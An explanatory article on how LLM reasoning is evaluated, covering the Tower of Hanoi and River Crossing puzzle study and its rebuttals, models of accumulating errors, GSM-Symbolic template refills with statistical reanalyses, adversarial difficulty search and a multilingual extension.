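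Only the size varies in these puzzles. Tower of Hanoi with five disks is always the same puzzle, and the Blocks World puzzles follow a fixed pattern for each number of blocks. The 25 attempts therefore measure how reliably a model solves one puzzle, not how well it solves different puzzles of the same size.

### What happened as the puzzles grew

Shojaee and colleagues describe three regimes. On small puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models and used less text. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models were ahead, and on large ones both types scored zero. The models' scores and ranking on small puzzles did not carry over to larger ones. With thinking on, Claude almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks but began to fail at eight.

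The models' reasoning grew longer as the puzzles got larger, then shortened near the point where accuracy collapsed, although the models were mostly far below their token limits. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. The researchers take it as a sign that reasoning effort scales with difficulty only up to a limit.

They also extracted every attempted solution from Claude's chains of thought and ran it through the simulator. On small puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, the correct solutions mostly came late. With eight or more disks, almost none of the attempts were correct at any stage.

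In another experiment, the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. For Tower of Hanoi, this was the standard recursive method: move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the others on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. The models still failed at roughly the same puzzle size as they did without the algorithm. The researchers had expected an improvement, since following a method should take much less work than finding one.

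A later version of the paper reports the same result for Checker Jumping, but that experiment is less informative. The pseudocode in the prompt tries each possible move in turn and backs up after a dead end, so a model following it still has to search for the solution, whereas the Tower of Hanoi algorithm determines every move.

### The objections and the replies

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that Alex Lawsen wrote mostly with the language model Claude Opus. He has since disowned it as a rebuttal. The news site The Decoder reported that he called it a joke filled with errors, and *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes him describing it as "obvious satire" and admitting that he "messed up". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, used the errors to dismiss the comment altogether (Marcus, *Five quick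 updates about that Apple reasoning paper*). However, at least one of the comment's objections was right, whatever Lawsen intended.

The first objection was that some answers were too long for the models to write out. Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per move, so listing the moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13. A model limited to 64,000 tokens could not pass at 13 disks, however well it reasoned. The Apple team removed the sizes above 12 from the later version.

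This doesn't explain failures at eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen claimed in an early version of the comment that the tokens needed grow with the square of the number of moves, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks, but later withdrew that calculation. The revised comment argues that models choose to stop early, and cites an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

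Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually comes long before the end, at around move 100 of 1,023 with 10 disks and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight. This is a good answer to the claim about stopping early, because the moves in a list that was only cut short could all be correct.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from the position where its last reply had ended. In 10 attempts at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks upwards. In a second experiment, two copies of the model took turns and did worse, with difficulties starting at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but got stuck in loops.

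Output length was therefore not the main cause, at least for this model. But asking for a few moves at a time doesn't reduce the total number of moves that have to be right, so occasional mistakes would still add up. It also makes the task harder in one way, because the model has to work out the next move from a half-finished position.

The objection about River Crossing was correct. If the boat holds k people, the puzzle has a solution only when k is at least 4 or the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1. With a three-person boat, at most five pairs can cross. The Apple team tested six or more pairs with a three-person boat, so a model that correctly recognised these puzzles as impossible scored zero.

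The later version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The researchers attribute the change to a shift in the puzzle's dynamics at six pairs, where the suitable boat holds four, and don't mention that the removed puzzles had no solution. They add that their conclusion still holds because most of their models failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles and got a very different result. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four, and small puzzles with a boat for two. It did worst with four and, especially, five pairs and a boat for three. This shows that the early failures in the Apple study were not general to reasoning models even in 2025, though it doesn't contradict them, since the two studies tested different models.

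The last objection was that the test should not have asked for a list of moves. Lawsen instead asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but ran too few trials to give a reliable figure. In the later version, the Apple team reply that they aimed to study reasoning, and that a program would reveal little because standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data.

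This is a fair point about Tower of Hanoi, a common programming exercise whose solution a model could recall without working anything out, but it weakens one of the team's reasons for using the puzzles, which was to avoid contamination. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asks why a test should leave out the code interpreter when ordinary chatbots have one. Accepting a program instead of a list of moves changes what the test measures, from how accurately the model carries out a long procedure by itself to whether it can solve the puzzle with its tools.

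### Slips in a long answer

The argument about method is hard to settle because, as with long sums, small error rates compound even if the method stays the same. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of a flawless run is 0.999 raised to the number of moves, or about 77% for 8 disks, 36% for 10 and 2% for 12.

A constant error rate per move doesn't fit the reported failures. If the first error with eight disks typically comes at around move 50, the error rate would be about 2% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the 31-move puzzle with five disks only 53% of the time, but Claude solved it almost every time. Either later moves are more error-prone than early ones, or the model behaves differently when the puzzle is larger.

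Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation of the first kind. If a transformer's attention weights the earlier tokens slightly wrongly, each of them adds a small error. In a long list of very similar tokens, these errors tend to push in the same direction, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the task. The model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the accuracy for a task of length c is

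γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ(s, x) is the incomplete gamma function, the same integral stopped at x. The parameter r measures the noise, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this case with independent slips, setting both to 98% accuracy for five disks as an illustration.

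| Disks | Moves | Accuracy with independent slips | Accuracy with accumulating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 98% | 98% |
| 6 | 63 | 96% | 62% |
| 7 | 127 | 93% | 21% |
| 8 | 255 | 86% | 6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 54% | 0.4% |

The method stays the same from five disks to eight, although accuracy in the right-hand column falls steeply. Such a fall is therefore not enough to show that a model's reasoning has broken down.

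Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In their version of Tower of Hanoi, the models had to write the first c moves for 10 disks. The researchers labelled the disks in random order, so a memorised solution would not help, and gave the models a rule for choosing which disk to move. Accuracy collapsed as it had in the Apple study and followed the curve closely. The formula for independent slips fitted the data poorly.

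Since the models were given the rule, the result is evidence that they failed to carry it out. It is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because a curve with two adjustable parameters can fit data that some other process produced. The researchers also found that a version in which the errors don't all act in the same direction fitted about as well. They preferred theirs because its values of q were easier to interpret.

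On one of their tasks, ordinary addition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were so erratic that the formula did not fit at all. When the prompt made the model follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, its accuracy matched the curve. The researchers think the erratic errors came from using different procedures for numbers of different lengths.

### Telling slips from a failure of method

Both sides can accept that supplying the algorithm did not help. The Apple team conclude that models are poor at following logical steps, while Raju and Netrapalli conclude that small errors accumulate. Better evidence would come from cases where the two explanations lead to different predictions.

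One such observation is where the first error occurs in puzzles of different sizes. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the complete solution for 10, so the first 1,023 moves are identical. If errors depended only on the moves written so far, a model should first go wrong at about the same place in both. Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude sometimes got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. It may have approached the larger puzzle differently, perhaps with less reasoning before it wrote the list, but individual runs also vary a lot. With a constant error rate of 1% per move, the first error comes at move 100 on average, yet 39% of runs fail by move 50. A tester would have to compare the distribution of first errors over many runs at each size.

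A second approach is to have the model choose a move several times from the same position. If its errors are scattered slips, most of these choices should be right, whereas a model with a wrong method would tend to make the same mistake each time. A tester could also correct the first wrong move and let the model continue. After a slip, the model should carry on as reliably as before, but a model that had lost the method would soon go wrong again.

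To check whether random token choice caused the collapse, the Apple team ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where a model always chooses its most probable next token. R1 still collapsed, so they concluded that random choice was not the main cause. But temperature zero doesn't remove errors inside the model's calculations, which are the kind that Raju and Netrapalli describe.

Temperature zero also makes repeated attempts at one puzzle nearly identical, so the 25 attempts give little more information than one. In Blocks World with four blocks, R1 failed at temperature zero but solved the puzzle 44.1% of the time with normal sampling, so a single attempt would fail more than half the time.

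### Three measures of size

A puzzle can be large because its solution is long, because each move has many options, or because every known method needs a lot of computation. The number of disks, pairs or blocks affects these properties differently in each puzzle.

Tower of Hanoi has very long solutions but is simple to solve. A position never allows more than three legal moves, and a short rule determines which one is right. Lawsen contrasts it with Blocks World, where solutions are short but finding the shortest one is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every large case. Finding a nearly shortest solution is easy. According to Lawsen, the original prompt asked for the shortest sequence of moves, while the simulator accepted any valid one. A model that followed the instructions was therefore attempting a harder task than the one the test scored. The prompt printed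 in the later version asks only for a sequence of moves.

Lawsen also states that the number of options per move in Blocks World grows with the square of the number of blocks. That applies when there is unlimited room for new stacks. The Apple puzzles have three stacks, so at most three blocks can be moved, each to one of two places. This gives at most six options per move, however many blocks there are.

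The number of possible positions doesn't explain the scores either. River Crossing with three pairs has 2⁷ = 128 positions, since each of the six people and the boat can be on either bank, and the rules forbid many of these. Tower of Hanoi with eight disks has 3⁸ = 6,561. But models in the Apple study could write 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi and went wrong at about the fourth crossing in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. They could not check this without the training data.

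River Crossing also shows that a larger puzzle can be easier. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Nobody is separated from their own agent, so the constraint is always met. Repeating this pattern takes 100 pairs across in 197 crossings with no planning. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, so with five pairs the solver has to split some of them up and check every group. This fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had more trouble with five pairs than with 100. In one passage, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues describe puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three as easier, but by their own rule these have no solution.

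A model's score on one puzzle can't be predicted from its score on another puzzle of the same length. Shojaee and colleagues accept this and use size mainly to compare results within each puzzle.

### Tools and harnesses that split the task

For a model with a code tool, the number of disks hardly matters, because the same few lines of code print the moves for 5 disks or 15. A test of such a model could use a variant that standard programs don't solve, such as one with a random starting position or an extra rule.

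All the puzzle scores above, including those in Raju and Netrapalli's 2026 paper, come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The puzzle sizes at which these models failed don't indicate the limits of the stronger models that followed. More recent work has examined how the software around a model affects its performance on long tasks.

This software, called a harness, controls what text the model receives at each step and runs its tools. A common design puts the whole history of the task into every prompt, so longer tasks produce longer and less familiar inputs. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) study an alternative called the Recursive Language Model, which stores the material outside the prompt. The model writes code that splits the material into pieces and sends each piece to a fresh language model call. The researchers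 call a task "locally in-distribution" if every call receives a familiar kind of input, even though the task as a whole is new. The recursive models that Yang and colleagues trained from scratch worked on a similar principle.

The main experiment used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model on short tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The tasks involved long texts rather than puzzles. They included finding particular items in a document, following connections in a network, and classifying many short passages and combining the results. With the recursive harness, scores on the longer tasks rose closely in step with scores on the short training tasks. Without a harness, the model often scored higher in training but improved less on the longer tasks.

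A simpler harness that could run code but not call other models also did well when a program could solve the task, as with the network. It did worse when each passage needed a judgement about its meaning. Without a harness, the model may have been at a disadvantage partly because some of the longer tests exceeded the amount of text it could normally process, and the researchers had to extend that limit artificially. The experiments compare whole systems, so the improvement doesn't mean that the language model inside had learned to handle longer inputs.

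The same idea could apply to Tower of Hanoi. A harness could store the position and ask the model for one move at a time in the same short format. This would remove the growing list of earlier moves, but errors would still accumulate. With 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of solving a 12-disk puzzle would remain 2%.

To improve on that, the harness could query the model three times for each move and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent, a wrong majority occurs about three times in a million moves, and the chance of solving 12 disks rises to about 99%. Voting doesn't help with positions that the model misreads in the same way every time.

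## Known questions refilled with new names and numbers

Testers who refill a question template with new names and numbers try to keep the amount of work the same. Making a puzzle larger adds work, so a lower score on the larger version doesn't prove that the puzzle was unfamiliar to the model. If accuracy falls on the refilled questions, the models may have partly memorised the originals. But the new numbers may also be harder, or the originals may happen to be easier for the models.

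### One hundred questions with fifty versions of each

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the Apple study that set the pattern, turned each of 100 random questions from the test set of GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark, into a template. A program confirmed that the original values met each template's conditions and gave the original answer. People then read 10 random instances of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

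The researchers generated 50 questions from each of the 100 templates, 5,000 in total. They divided these into 50 test sets, each with one question per template, and ran 25 models on them. Every prompt began with eight solved examples from GSM8K and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows percentage accuracy for some of the models, including on three altered versions of the test.

| Model | 100 originals | Refilled | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
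|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In the full results of Mirzadeh and colleagues, 22 of the 25 models scored lower on the refilled questions than on the 100 originals and three scored higher, although the paper says that all models did worse. Changing only the names had a small effect, changing the numbers had a larger one, and changing both had the largest. Across the 50 sets of refilled questions, the gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9b and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

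### Longer questions and irrelevant clauses

For the harder versions, the researchers added one or two clauses to each template. In one question, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. An extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. A second extra clause takes 25% off any bill over $10, which reduces it to $18.

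Most models lost accuracy with each added clause, and lost more with the second than with the first. Mirzadeh and colleagues see this as a sign of pattern matching, because the number of reasoning steps grows only linearly. But they also note that a clause doesn't always add exactly one step. Applying a discount that depends on the total is a different kind of step from adding another price band, so the second clause may be harder than the first. The best model, o1-preview, did about equally well on all these versions.

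Scores fell much further on GSM-NoOp, which adds irrelevant clauses to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini scored more than 65 points lower than on GSM8K, and even o1-preview fell to 77.4%. Adding eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause, to the prompt made no clear difference for Llama3-8B, although some weaker models improved a lot.

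Drops of this size can't be due to chance or slightly larger numbers. But some of the questions are ambiguous. In one, a shopper buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might also take the "if" as an instruction to leave them out. The study reports no scores for people, so we can't tell whether the drops come from a failure to ignore irrelevant facts or from a reasonable assumption that a question mentions facts for a reason.

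Mirzadeh and colleagues say their results support the hypothesis that current language models cannot reason formally and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. Their best evidence is the drop in scores when irrelevant clauses are added to the questions. The drops on refilled questions are weaker evidence, because many of them are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

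### How much 5,000 answers can show

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of the refilled questions, which come from 100 templates with 50 instances each. Let pᵢ be its chance of answering a random instance of template i correctly. Some templates are harder than others, so pᵢ varies between templates, with a variance of 0.05. Within a template, a single answer has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which averages 0.11 across templates. These two variances add up to 0.16, the variance of a single answer when overall accuracy is 80% (0.8 × 0.2).

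If all 5,000 answers were independent, the standard error of the score would be √(0.16/5,000), or 0.6 points. But a model that misunderstands a template will probably get most of its 50 instances wrong. The right calculation treats the score as an average of 100 template averages:

√((0.05 + 0.11/50) / 100) = 0.023, or 2.3 points.

The 5,000 answers therefore contain as much information as about 307 independent ones. Generating more instances hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 2.2 points. Doubling the number of templates would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points.

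This assumes that the templates are a random sample from a wider range of school questions and that the program draws each instance independently. For someone interested only in these 100 templates, differences between them add no error, and the standard error is 0.5 points.

A comparison with the 100 originals is less precise. Pairing each original with the refills of its own template cancels out the template's difficulty, but each original still provides only one right-or-wrong answer. The standard error of the difference is

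√((0.11 + 0.11/50) / 100) = 0.033, or 3.3 points.

Without pairing, the standard error would be 4.6 points. Even with pairing, a drop must be about 6.6 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, and a real drop of that size would reach significance only half the time. More refills would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the originals. The calculation assumes that an original behaves like one more random refill if the model has no special familiarity with it.

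Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the score on the original questions as exact. Gemma2-9b's average fell by 7.9 points, and its scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 2.99 points. Dividing by √50 gives a standard error of 0.42 points, so the drop looks like 19 standard errors. The paired formula, with the same standard deviation, gives a standard error of 3.0 points and a drop of 2.6 standard errors. This is still significant for a single model, but the evidence is far weaker.

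In 2025 Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that the test should treat the original questions as a second sample. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they disagree with those assumptions. In their view, someone who truly understands a question will answer every version of it correctly, so a model that gets the original right should also get every refill right. The model in the worked example does not meet this standard, because after it answers an original correctly, its chance of answering a random refill of the same template correctly is (0.05 + 0.8²)/0.8, or 86%.

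This argument and the spread between the 50 sets both support a claim about consistency, which doesn't depend on the originals. With a within-template variance of 0.11, scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so the best and worst of 50 sets typically differ by about 15 points. We would therefore expect the reported gaps of 12 to 15 points from any model that answers some refills correctly and others incorrectly. The gaps don't show that the model had memorised the originals, because random slips would produce them too.

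### A re-analysis of 20 models

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the original 25 models again, on the same 100 originals and 5,000 refills. They analysed each model's answers with a mixed model, a regression that allows for answers that come in groups. It has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · Variant + uᵢ.

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and Variant is 0 for an original and 1 for a refill. The random effect uᵢ, drawn from a normal distribution, makes template i harder or easier than average. The coefficient β₁ measures the effect of refilling, which multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^β₁, the odds ratio. For Gemma-2-9b, the odds ratio was 0.43. If the model had an 80% chance of answering a template's original question correctly (odds of 4 to 1), its chance on a refill would be about 63%. The average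 drop across templates is smaller because refilling makes little difference to templates that a model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

To measure the uncertainty, the researchers resampled the 100 templates with replacement 2,000 times for each model and fitted the regression to each sample. Resampling whole templates kept the 50 refills of each question together. The researchers then calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if refilling had no effect.

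Eight of the 20 models changed significantly at the 5% level. Twenty tests at this level would produce about one significant result on average even if no effect existed. After a correction for the number of tests, only the drop for Phi-2 remained significant. The paired formula and the regression give similar answers in several cases. For Gemma-2-9b, which fell from 69.0% to 61.1% in this run, the formula gives a drop of 2.3 standard errors and a p-value of about 0.02, and the researchers report 0.024.

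Długosz and colleagues found a significant drop in 8 of 20 models and call the effect "strikingly less prevalent" than the original study implied. But 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the refills, and the average change across all 20 was a drop of 5.3 points. If every model really lost 5.3 points and the standard error were 3.3, about a third would show a significant drop. The result therefore fits a moderate drop in nearly every model about as well as a drop in only a few.

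The 19 drops also aren't independent evidence, because all the models answered the same questions. If the 100 original questions happened to have easy numbers, every model would do worse on the refilled versions, including models that had never seen GSM8K.

Some individual scores also differed greatly between the two studies. In the original study, Gemma-7b's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 25.6%, but in the new run it barely changed, from 48.0% to 47.7%. Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 74.6% in the original study but fell from 55.0% to 47.4% in the new run. Długosz and colleagues suspect different model versions or small differences in the prompts. Another possible cause is that someone entered one model's result twice. In the original results, five base models, including Gemma-7b and Llama3-8B, have exactly the same refilled score as their instruction-trained versions.

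The re-analysis covers only open models from 2024 or earlier with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The researchers didn't repeat the tests with added clauses or irrelevant information, so their criticism doesn't address the largest drops in the original study.

### Larger numbers in the new questions

The refilled questions also contain larger numbers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the ranges close to the original values but widened them slightly to get enough valid combinations, because many combinations broke the templates' conditions. They judged that the overall range did not increase significantly.

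Długosz and colleagues compared the numbers in the original questions and the refills using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It was 0.12, meaning that the share of numbers below some cut-off was 12 percentage points lower in the refills than in the originals. They report a p-value below 0.001, but the test assumes that every number is independent, and numbers from 50 refills of one template are not. The original study's figures also show more three-digit answers and fewer one- and two-digit answers in the refills.

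To allow for this, the researchers gave each question a score γ, the sum of log₁₀ n over all the whole numbers n written as digits in its text. A version of the cooking question from GSM-Symbolic with the numbers 6, 30, 10 and 180 has a γ of 5.5. With 10, 50, 20 and 200, γ is 6.3. They then added this score, centred on its mean, to the regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · Variant + β₂ · γ + uᵢ.

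For Phi-2, each extra unit of γ multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76. An 80% chance of answering the cooking question correctly with the smaller numbers would fall to about 76% with the larger ones. The table shows the eight models with significant changes, before and after the researchers adjusted for number size.

| Model | Originals | Refills | Odds ratio (p-value) | Odds ratio allowing for number size (p-value) |
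|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 (<0.001) | 0.31 (<0.001) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.239) |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.207) |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) |
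| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.133) |

Four of the eight effects lost statistical significance. Number size explains much of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini, since the odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59. It explains little for Gemma-2b, whose odds ratio hardly changed while its p-value rose from just below 0.05 to just above it.

Długosz and colleagues also changed the solved examples in the prompt so that the models wrote a Python function and the computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2's accuracy rose slightly from the original questions to the refilled ones with one version of this prompt (63.0% to 66.6%) and fell slightly with another (66.0% to 63.8%). The 20-point drop had disappeared, which suggests that arithmetic errors were its main cause. Number size no longer had a significant effect on any of the eight models when they wrote code.

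A small change to the examples in the prompt could affect accuracy more than new numbers in the questions. When the researchers reworded the examples' solutions in plain language, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the original questions fell from 55% to 21%, partly because it gave many empty answers. Five of the eight models showed no significant drop from original to refilled questions with any of the four alternative prompts. Their drop with the original prompt may have depended on its familiar format bringing out memorised solutions, or these models may just respond inconsistently to changes in format.

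In the original study, Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to rule out arithmetic as a cause by extracting the calculations from Gemma2-9b-it's answers. They found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the refills. This small difference compounds because a solution contains several calculations. If there are four independent ones, the chance that all are correct is 95.7% on GSM8K and 93.4% on the refills. Arithmetic slips could therefore account for about 2 of the 8 points this model lost in that study.

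A cleaner design would use new numbers of the same size as the originals, or measure the effect of number size separately. Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic failures shouldn't count as reasoning errors. That distinction matters for claims about how a model works, but much less for someone who needs the right total.

### Searching for hard refills

Random refills estimate a model's average performance over all the values a template allows, but they can miss a small group of values on which the model nearly always fails. Mondorf and colleagues designed logic-preserving difficulty scaling (LPDS) to search for such values. The search needs a measure of how close the model is to failing, because marking answers only as right or wrong doesn't show which direction to move in.

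Their main measure compares a model's written solution with its own successful ones. For each template, they collect 200 solutions that led to correct answers. While a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers average these lists over all the tokens of a solution, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, to get a single vector H. They fit a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ to the 200 vectors. The difficulty of a new refill is then the Mahalanobis distance of its solution, in squared form:

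(H − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (H − μ).

The formula gives more weight to deviations in directions where the correct solutions vary little. If H had only two independent components, with variances of 4 and 0.25 among correct solutions, a deviation of 2 units from the mean would score 2²/4 = 1 along the first and 2²/0.25 = 16 along the second.

When a wrong and a correct solution by Llama-3.1-8B to refilled GSM-Symbolic questions were paired at random, the wrong one had the larger distance 80% of the time (chance is 50%). A simpler measure, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to reach the nearest correct solution, did almost as well at 78%. The model's uncertainty about its words helped little in telling wrong solutions from correct ones. Both distances use the model's answer, so they measure how hard a question is for that model and may rank questions differently for another.

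The search itself is a beam search, which keeps a short list of the best candidates and repeatedly tries to improve on them. It works as follows:

1. Start with one version of the question.
2. Create new versions by changing one name or number at a time in each question on the list, and add some random versions. Discard any that break the template's rules.
3. Rank the new versions by a quick estimate that uses only the text of the question.
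4. Have the model solve the most promising ones, along with some chosen at random, and calculate the distance for each solution.
5. Keep the 16 versions with the largest distances, and repeat for 15 rounds.

The random versions help the search when it gets stuck. In the cooking question, the peeling rate must divide the total evenly. If the rate is 6 and the total is 180, changing only the total to 200 breaks this rule, so the search can't reach 200 in one step. A random version could start with a total of 200 and a rate that divides it.

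After six rounds, Llama-3.1-8B answered none of the listed questions correctly on at least half the templates. The researchers also calculated accuracy over all the versions the search had explored, up to 3,840 per template, and compared it with accuracy on the same number of random refills. Relative to the GSM8K originals, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy dropped by 17.6% with the search and 9.7% with random refills, while Qwen-2.5-72B's dropped by 9.0% and 2.2%. Llama-3.1-70B was the most robust, with a drop of 2.3% under the search.

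Mondorf and colleagues summarise these results as drops up to five times larger than with random sampling. This ratio is a poor measure because it divides by the drop with random sampling, which is small and uncertain. If chance had made the originals 2 points easier or harder for Qwen-2.5-72B, both of its drops would shift by 2 points, and the ratio would change from about 4 to 2.6 or 35. The difference between the two drops is a safer measure. It would stay at 6.8 points because the score on the originals cancels out.

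Average accuracy and near-worst-case accuracy measure different things. Suppose a model fails on 2% of the versions that a template allows. Random refills will put its accuracy at about 98%, which is the useful figure for someone whose questions resemble the generator's. With 50 refills, the tester has a 36% chance of seeing no failures. An effective search for failing versions will find them and give an accuracy near zero. This matters if someone might choose inputs to cause a failure, or if a single error would have serious consequences. But the search would give the same result for a model that failed on 30% of versions, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would see a failure.

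The search can also miss harder versions than those it finds, so its result may not be the worst case. For small templates, it is simpler to test every valid set of numbers. The cooking template has only 2,096 such sets, fewer than the search may explore, so a tester could run them all with one name and one food.

A search for failures will also find faults in the test. If some values make a question ambiguous or its stored answer wrong, the model will seem to fail on them, and the search will move towards them. Someone needs to read the hardest versions before attributing the failures to the model.

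Mondorf and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on versions it had got wrong, then tested it on other templates. Accuracy on those templates rose from 69.3% to 72.9% after training on the easiest third of these versions, to 81.1% after the middle third and to 83.0% after the hardest third. The test used only about 15 templates, so the 2-point difference between the middle and hardest thirds could easily be chance. The larger gain over the easiest third is more convincing.

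### Templates without annotators and in other languages

Writing templates by hand takes time, which is one reason GSM-Symbolic has only 100. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) had a language model do most of this work. In one GSM8K question, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The model writes the total as a + a/d, with a = 48 and d = 2, and a program checks that this gives the original answer, 72. The model then proposes new values, such as 30 and 5, and the program calculates the new answer, 36. Finally, the model lists the phrases to change, such as "half as many" to "a fifth as many", and the program makes only those changes.

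The researchers applied this to three collections of word problems and tested DeepSeek-R1 70B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B. On GSM8K, accuracy dropped by 12 to 26 points in the completed runs. MAWPS and MultiArith have shorter and more regular questions, and most scores on them stayed near or above 98%.

The GSM8K drops are surprisingly large, given that GPT-4o had lost almost nothing on GSM-Symbolic in 2024. Part of the drop could come from how the researchers chose the questions. They used only originals that GPT-OSS had answered correctly, so its score on them was 100% by construction. The model in the worked example would fall to 86% on new versions of such questions even if it had memorised nothing. A stronger model, with 95% accuracy and a between-template variance of 0.03, would be expected to fall only to 98%.

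Errors in the rewriting could also lower the scores. A question may mention the same quantity twice, and if the program changes only one mention, the text no longer matches the stored answer. Barker and colleagues check for this and keep only the examples that pass, but they describe their checks as practical filters that can't prove the two versions equivalent. Such errors are more likely in GSM8K because its questions are longer than those in the other collections, so they could explain part of the pattern in the results.

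Memorisation is also possible. The researchers started from 1,885 correctly answered GSM8K questions, but the test set has only 1,319, so some must have come from GSM8K's published training set.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) extended the templates to 15 languages. Native speakers translated them with help from language models and adapted names, currencies and units. Each language has the same 100 templates with 20 instances of each, for a total of 30,000 questions. Because the templates match, a low score in Marathi, for instance, can't come from a harder selection of problems, and the researchers could fit a mixed-effects model with separate random effects for the template, the language and the model tested.

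Larger models did better, as did models that reasoned before answering, and scores were higher in languages with more text on the web. According to the fitted model, a system with 32 billion parameters does as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English. For a new language, the researchers could predict a model's accuracy to within 6.0 points without testing it in that language, and to within 4.2 points after testing it on 10 templates. They used only open models, so these figures may not apply to the leading closed ones.

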